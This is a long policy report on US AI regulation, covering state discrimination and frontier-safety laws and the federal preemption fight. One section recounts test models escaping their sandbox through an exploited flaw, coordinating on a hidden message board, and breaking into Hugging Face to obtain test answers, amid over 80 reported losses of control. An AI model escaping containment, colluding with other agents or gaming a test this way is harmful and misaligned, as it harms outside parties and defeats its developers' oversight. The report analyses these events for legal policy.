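I find that reply convincing for explicit promises like the vendor's, but it undermines the claim against Colorado. If the offence is hiding the correction, the vendor can make the correction, tell the employer, and obey both governments. Moriarty makes this point about the original act, and it applies more strongly to the replacement, which is largely about disclosure. To show a conflict, the FTC would have to argue that Colorado's law stands in the way of what Congress intended, perhaps by making hidden steering more likely. According to Moriarty, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called that kind of preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

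Precedent also weighs against enforcing a policy statement as if it were law. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission published a statement of principles for the internet, and in 2008 it tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The pro-market International Center for Law & Economics also told the FTC that it may lack a viable basis for enforcement, and that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

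EFF and its partners prefer a narrower remedy. A rule could require companies to publish existing information, such as the system prompt, rather than describe their own ideology. That would expose some hidden steering, including any instruction to favour one group, but not a preference that a developer had trained into the model.

### Texas asks about intent

In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, filed a bill similar to Colorado's law, with a duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and a category of high-risk systems. After industry objected, he replaced it in March 2025 with a much narrower bill, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

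Texas's HB 149 forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take precautions because it was aimed at carelessness, but precautions would be irrelevant to the intentional discrimination that the Texas law targets.

The table applies the three laws to the tool that passed 50% of men and 30% of women.

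| | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | Texas, 2025 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did wrong | Failed to take reasonable care against discrimination | Failed to provide documents, notices or explanations | Intended to discriminate |
| Role of the 0.6 ratio | Sign of a risk the company should have looked for | Evidence only under older civil rights laws | Not enough by itself |
| Employer's duties before using the tool | Risk programme, impact assessment, notice | Notice | None specific to private hiring |
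| What a rejected applicant receives | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a person | Explanation and human review | Nothing new |
| Status | Replaced before it took effect | Applies from January 2027; enforcement paused | In force |

To win a case in Texas, the attorney general would need something like an email telling engineers to screen out women, or a system prompt with that instruction. Amazon's tool would almost certainly have been lawful under HB 149, since its designers evidently didn't want it to mark women down. But the Texas rule gives companies no reason to move places between groups just to be safe, and it is easy to follow for a small firm that can't afford yearly assessments. Its penalties are heavy, at up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot cure, but a company that never measures its results is unlikely to leave evidence that it knew about them.

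Federal law still applies in both states. A Texan can sue over a hiring tool's disparate impact, as applicants in California are doing against Workday, which sells screening software. But Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases the lowest priority, so applicants will mostly have to bring them on their own. They will have to find out that software rejected them and obtain figures for everyone else it screened. HB 149 does not require private employers to disclose either.

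## Rules that follow from the frontier hazard frame

State laws on frontier hazards deal with events that could kill dozens of people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, whereas discrimination law deals with individuals whom an employer or a bank has turned down. The frontier hazard laws place the main duties on the company that trained the model. California's first attempt at such a law failed in 2024, but California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder ones that share a definition of catastrophe.

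### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model, if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million, according to Inside Global Tech.

The bill's central term was "critical harm". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists three main kinds. The first is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties. The second is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The third is the same level of harm caused by a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

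An early draft of the bill relied on a "positive safety determination", which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described as a finding that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. That is hard to establish because testers can miss a dangerous capability. The less strict bill that passed required developers to write and follow a safety protocol and barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. They also had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any event that increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

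Wiener wanted the state to act before a disaster. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he said, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to sorting models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions.

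Colorado's legislators had built their discrimination law around that second set of questions four months earlier. Those questions suit a model that screens tenants, which is risky because of how a landlord uses it, much better than a model that can design a pathogen, which is dangerous wherever someone runs it. Newsom's first objection is the stronger one for weapons, and Biden's order had partly addressed it by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

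Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if it was based on evidence.

### One definition in three states

Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the computation threshold that Newsom had criticised, but requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to update it. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The biggest change from the first bill is that SB 53 does not forbid a company to release a dangerous model.

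SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then adds, how it uses outside testers and how it protects model weights. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them gets around the company's oversight. The company picks its own thresholds, so the law makes voluntary promises enforceable but does not set their content.

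New York adopted nearly the same rules after a longer process. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing most of it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill the legislature first passed set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. The final act lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

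Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have required audits, starting in 2030, and would have set the casualty threshold at 100 people instead of 50.

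| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
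| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
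| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". A company that prepares for one state's law has done most of the work for the others, although New York's act exempts universities and covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

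The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million, the threshold for counting as large. In California, smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but SB 53 lists no fine for those that don't.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company complied with the act, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year by following that framework. An auditor could still catch a company that describes close monitoring in its framework but doesn't carry it out.

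The fixed threshold will also cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by then, while some smaller models may be able to do what only the largest can do today. Trump's June order avoids this problem by having officials judge each model's abilities, but the public can't see the test they use.

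### What the definition leaves out

Under these laws, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves enough damage in a single incident from one of three model behaviours: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

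Amazon's hiring tool would fail each part of that test. It injured nobody and damaged no property, its effects were spread over many separate applications, and marking down a résumé is not on the list of behaviours. A chatbot that spreads false claims about an election would also fail, since misinformation isn't on the list. The European code of practice includes harmful manipulation among its main risks, but the three American laws do not.

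A chatbot that talks a teenager into suicide has contributed to one death, which is 50 short of the threshold, and the conversation involved no weapon, cyberattack or escape. Another part of the laws requires a developer to report even a single injury if a loss of control or a theft of model weights caused it. But a chatbot that does harm while working as its developer allowed has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

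The words "single incident" can also exclude very large total losses. Suppose a model runs a fraud by itself and takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 people. Theft by deception is on the list, and the losses come to $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the law would apply only if a court treated the thefts as a single incident.

The definition has two explicit exceptions. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, so a chatbot that repeats a library book on toxins has not created a catastrophic risk. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in a weapon that chose its own targets, one of the uses Anthropic had refused to permit, the statute would not cover any resulting deaths.

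These omissions were mostly deliberate. Fisher Phillips contrasts the RAISE Act with the larger number of state AI laws on bias, discrimination and consumer deception, and Wiener always expected other bills to deal with those problems. SB 53's duties also explicitly add to existing legal obligations, so a Californian rejected by a hiring tool has the same civil rights claims as before. The omissions matter more in a state whose only AI law is a frontier law.

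### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models outside human control carried out a cyberattack, a frontier hazard that the legislators had named. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They ran in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software packages.

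KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes what followed, based on OpenAI's account. The models found an unknown flaw in the package service and used it to gain more privileges. They moved from computer to computer in OpenAI's research network until they reached one that was online. They reasoned that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to their test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

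METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the answers. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets and nothing else that customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

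SB 53 had been in force for six months. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the break-in fits them poorly:

| What a developer must report | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at the model weights, and a person is hurt or killed | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, with over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
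| Loss of control of a model hurts or kills a person | Control was lost, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely | Arguable |

The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reads this exclusion as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The state would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. The secret message board is better evidence of that than the exploitation of a flaw in a package service, which is closer to breaking in than to lying.

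Earlier versions of these laws would have covered the break-in much more clearly. SB 1047 required reports of events that merely raised the risk of disaster. The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 did too, and its examples included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq. In September 2025, California's legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York adopted California's definition in March, less than four months before the break-in.

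The narrower trigger could keep a small state office from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, since testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and 80 reports are not many for an office to read. The state could also have asked for a brief log of minor cases and a full account of the serious ones.

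Reporting would have added little in the Hugging Face case, since the victim found the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. The reporting duty matters more for incidents that no outsider notices. Even then, the public would learn little, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and provides only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027.

### California's lawsuit

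On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws that don't mention AI: the Unfair Competition Law and a provision on public nuisance, which means interference with a right that a whole community shares.

Bonta claims that OpenAI deceived the public by saying that it tested models under strict control and constant supervision. According to the complaint, the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the testing environment, and by its own account it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In the nuisance claim, which concerns future harm, Bonta argues that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's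 unsafe experiments.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had put models it knew to be dangerous into a flawed environment, and it dismisses "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems". It treats loss of control as an industrial accident for which a careless owner can be held responsible.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other companies have the same problem may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is a weak defence to the charge of misleading customers. No court has ruled yet.

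The older laws give Bonta stronger tools than SB 53, under which he can ask for fines. In this suit he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines in this suit are modest, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total for both defendants would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled.

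State attorneys general can also use ordinary law where legislators have passed nothing on frontier models. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition that includes Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe was an imminent risk to its members' states. Marshall and Bird are Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat.

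Criminal law is less useful. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, Americans would call it cyber-espionage and probably a crime under the federal hacking statute. But that statute targets people who intend to break in, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff meant to attack Hugging Face. Texas's law on AI discrimination has a similar gap because it covers intentional discrimination but not carelessness.

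So far, then, the response has come mostly through ordinary liability law, and it has been slow. The suit came four months after the attack, and Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, and he had to investigate to find the total. A wider reporting duty would have given him many of those facts at the start.

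SB 53 may still help Bonta in another way. It makes a large developer liable for breaking its own framework and for making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Bonta accuses OpenAI of similar conduct, and a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under the older Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

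### The charge of regulating speculation

Sceptics think legislators should not have written these laws. In a 2023 statement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that published the 2024 report sorting worries about AI by remedy, objected to policy based on speculative dangers. A rule's burdens are immediate, but its benefit depends on preventing an event that has never happened. If no catastrophe follows, supporters and opponents can still disagree about whether the rule worked or was never needed.

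It is hard to settle whether a frontier law is worth its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that one costs developers $50 million a year in total. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by five percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from a reporting rule. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, a reduction of 0.05 points is enough. Nobody can measure a change that small, so anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule. But if policymakers ignored every danger without a measured probability, they could not prepare for most kinds of disaster until one had happened.

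Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They think an ability that a model shows in a laboratory becomes dangerous mainly as people put it to use, which leaves time to notice problems and adapt.

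Critics of these rules prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, to policies that try to keep people from getting dangerous abilities. One example is phishing, where the harm depends on who sends the email. Training a model to refuse will therefore block honest users and miss dishonest ones. Email filters and secure logins act on the attack itself, so they work whichever model wrote the message. Control over models is also fragile, because one leaked or freely downloadable model can undo it.

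This is a strong argument against licensing models, and a fairly strong one against SB 1047, which would have made a developer judge before release whether strangers might someday cause a disaster. It is much weaker against the laws that passed. SB 53, for example, contains some version of three measures that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour: developer transparency, reports of harmful events and whistleblower protection. All three help a society notice trouble early.

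Supporters of the frontier laws sometimes use the same analogies. At the signing of SB 315, Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel and said the harms were not theoretical, the Daily Herald reports. Those are all normal technologies that governments have regulated. Ten days after the signing, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems.

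The events of 2026 count against part of the sceptics' case. An autonomous cyberattack on another company has now happened, and it came from models in testing, at least one of them unreleased. The slow spread of AI through the economy therefore didn't protect Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to keep control with familiar engineering, such as monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access. Such methods may still work, since by Bonta's account OpenAI applied them badly. But the July break-in shows that a leading developer can fail at them, which is a reason for someone outside the company to check.

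Other facts favour the sceptics. No deaths or injuries are reported, and Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out on its own, as advocates of resilience would hope. But a rural hospital would be less able to do that than a software company full of AI specialists. The repairs that followed Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring were also a form of resilience, but software makers could start early only because Anthropic had tested the model and warned them. Resilience depends on such warnings, and testing and reporting rules are one way to get them when a developer would rather stay quiet.

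The evidence on biological weapons has changed less. The break-in did not show whether a model can help a novice through an actual biological attack, so a law aimed at that danger still rests on laboratory tests and judgment. Recovery would also be far slower, because a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, while a company can often install a security patch within hours of receiving it.

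## Which risks states may regulate: the fight over preemption

To override state AI laws, Congress has to specify which ones. A preemption clause normally names a subject that states may no longer regulate, then lists exceptions. Its drafters therefore decide which dangers the federal government will regulate, which ones states may regulate, and which ones nobody will. They also decide whether states may exceed the federal standard (a floor) or not (a ceiling). Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have put forward half a dozen versions, which treat state discrimination laws quite differently from state laws on frontier AI.

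### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans put the first version of preemption into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or otherwise regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt and laws that apply to everyone. A rejected job applicant could still have sued under an ordinary civil rights statute, but a state could not have required the employer to audit its hiring software or a developer to publish a safety framework. The clause did not distinguish between social risks and frontier hazards, and Congress offered no federal rules on either in return.

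Supporters of preemption mostly cited the cost of state regulation and competition with China. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued in Lawfare that a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could undermine American innovation just as that competition was intensifying. In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a state senator quotes them and replies that they exaggerated the costs of regulation and played down the costs of having none.

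Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, and in July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because some of the ban's backers, including Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told Punchbowl News that House leaders were looking for another bill and considering attaching the ban to the annual defence bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) circulated the report and called the idea "AI amnesty".

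State politicians in both parties objected. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford, 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). Republican states were writing their own technology rules, which their governors defended against the White House. Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, concluded that a future moratorium would need some substantive federal policy attached to have any realistic chance.

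### Order 14365

Trump did not wait for one. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after the attempts in Congress had failed. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Trump instead told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that made models alter truthful answers, or that forced developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment.
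- Commerce was also to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, as far as existing statutes allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that changes truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception, which led to its proposed statement of July 2026.

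Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, describes the order as an attempt to preempt state laws on frontier AI. Its passages on disclosure do fit California's SB 53. But Trump singled out Colorado's law, which he said might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order therefore threatened discrimination rules on the grounds that they might require false results, as well as frontier rules on the grounds that they require disclosure.

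Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI rules, but told them to exempt child safety, most rules on data centres, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they don't stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's child safety law, though that would be a surprising case for the administration to bring.

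### The March framework

The White House published its four-page recommendations to Congress on 20 March 2026. They would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Courts already use that phrase when they weigh the burden a state law places on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that the White House version includes no benefits to weigh against the burden. If a bias audit slowed a company's use of AI, a court could find the burden undue no matter how much discrimination the audit uncovered.

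States would also have to leave the development of AI alone, on the grounds that it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. They could not penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything a person may lawfully do without it. This last limit can be a problem when AI changes the effects of a lawful activity. Setting a price is lawful, as Just Security notes, but competitors who feed their private data into the same pricing program can coordinate much faster than antitrust law was designed for.

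General laws would survive preemption, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Just Security expects that the state frontier laws and Colorado's act would not. Some rules are hard to classify, such as a requirement to audit hiring software. It enforces a general ban on discrimination, but its text is about software, and the White House did not explain which of these decides whether it survives.

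In exchange, Congress would require developers only to protect children, mainly through age checks and limits on sexual content. The framework has no rules on discrimination in jobs, loans or housing and does not require testing of frontier models before release. At that point, the administration was asking states to give up regulating both groups of risks rather than offering to trade one for the other.

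Just Security also accuses AI companies of telling legislators that existing law already covers AI, then telling judges that it does not. In court, for example, companies argue that a chatbot is a service and that product liability law covers only products. The complaint is fair, but judges can reject the companies' argument, as the judge in the Character Technologies case did for claims about the app's design.

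### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had changed her mind. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's main subjects as model safety and the workforce.

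Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, as they already do in California. They would also have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and repeat the audit every six months. The auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises and whether those promises were good enough. Illinois's law doesn't require the second check. CAISI would move out of NIST, receive $100 million a year and oversee the auditors. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

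The draft contained much less on social risks. Employers would have to give notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The Commerce Department would study how officials pressure AI companies over content moderation, which reflects conservatives' concern about speech rather than progressives' concern about misinformation.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that a California law on disclosing training data would also be preempted. States could still enforce laws on how people use AI after its release.

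The line between development and use is not always clear. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to judge a state law by its effect, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law did not let the state give. By the same reasoning, a rule for chatbots that a company could obey only by retraining its model would regulate development.

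On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's replacement act and Texas's HB 149, and perhaps some state laws on children and chatbots. The Texas law is narrow, but it covers both developers and deployers.

This bill came closer than any before it to offering frontier rules in exchange for ending discrimination rules. Bullock, who works mainly on catastrophic risk, called the draft's federal framework the best yet but judged that the bill would do more harm than good if it kept that clause. Groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

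### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and then introduced a much narrower bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, their civil rights and privacy rules for people who use AI, their protections for minors, and the rules for their own purchasing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the kind of law this restriction targets.

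Colorado's act would probably remain in force under the ban. An employer's duty to explain a rejection falls under the exception for civil rights rules. A developer's duty to document a hiring tool is unrelated to catastrophe, so the ban would not apply to it. The ban also would not block California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, since the suit relies on general consumer and nuisance law.

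The federal duties would increase with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on it and notify the government of serious incidents. A large developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a published framework and a yearly audit. A very large one, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed verifier to continually assess whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold misses.

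The bill is much stronger on incidents than the state laws. It counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in, and probably many of its 80 other losses of control.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new written finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

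No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe in any other way. That rule would have made the June restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 harder to impose, but officials could still have described the danger as serious but not imminent and used export controls as before.

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the changes but listed several remaining problems. The ban on state laws would take effect at once and has no end date, but the group's president, Brad Carson, expects the market for auditors to take years to develop. The bill's timetable partly supports his concern, since the ban would start a year before developers had to publish their frameworks. Carson also fears that loose drafting could lead the ban to block laws that protect patients and consumers. The clause on incident reports covers any "material failure of a safety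 mitigation" and doesn't say that the failure must involve a catastrophic risk. The ban might therefore stop a state from requiring developers to report chatbots that give dangerous medical advice.

Another problem is that officials could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, covering it would take another act of Congress, and states could not write their own reporting rules for it.

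### Talks in the Senate

Three senators were working on a separate bill in September: John Thune, the majority leader; Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account based mostly on unnamed aides. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court.

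The duty in the bill resembles the one in Colorado's 2024 act, but it covers catastrophes instead of discrimination. Cruz has said his own interest is in biological and nuclear threats. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether it would override three frontier statutes or a hundred laws of all kinds. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

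Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. By the end of that month, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

| Proposal | New federal duties | State laws displaced | State laws kept | What happened |
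|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Almost all laws specific to AI, for ten years, later five | General laws; laws that ease adoption of AI | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Child safety | Frontier laws; Colorado's act; anything "unduly" burdensome | General laws, including on children and fraud | Recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Frontier frameworks, incident reports and audits; layoff notices | Laws on developing models, for three years | General laws; rules on use after release | Sponsors reworked its frontier provisions |
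| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier frameworks, incident reports and audits; emergency orders | Frontier disclosure, audit and incident rules, with no end date | General laws; civil rights rules for users of AI; protection of minors | Introduced; revision announced in November |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block models | State AI laws, scope unclear | Unclear | No published text |

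### Is one kind of rule paying for the other?

The FRONTIER Act would mostly replace state frontier rules with federal ones, the "one-to-one" bargain Bullock had recommended. Its narrower preemption clause also won support. Public Knowledge, which had attacked the Federal Trade Commission's statement on bias, endorsed the bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. In another release on the same site, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. The drafters evidently chose the wider trade in the June draft, and they could drop it without losing the bill's sponsors in either party.

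Discrimination rules are still in a weaker position than frontier rules. None of these proposals would create a federal requirement to check hiring or lending systems for bias. The administration can also keep challenging Colorado's approach in court and through the Federal Trade Commission, whatever Congress does about frontier models. Federal law already bans discrimination in hiring and housing, as supporters of preemption can point out, but its protection is weaker when the harm is unintended, because federal agencies now leave most of those cases to private lawsuits.

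The Senate talks could also revive the wider trade. A Democrat who badly wants power to block dangerous models might accept a broad override of state laws to get it, and a Republican who dislikes licensing might ask for the same override in exchange for accepting licensing.

### One standard or fifty

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue for uniform rules across states. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard to build on", and Rep. Scott Peters contrasts the bill with a "fifty-state patchwork".

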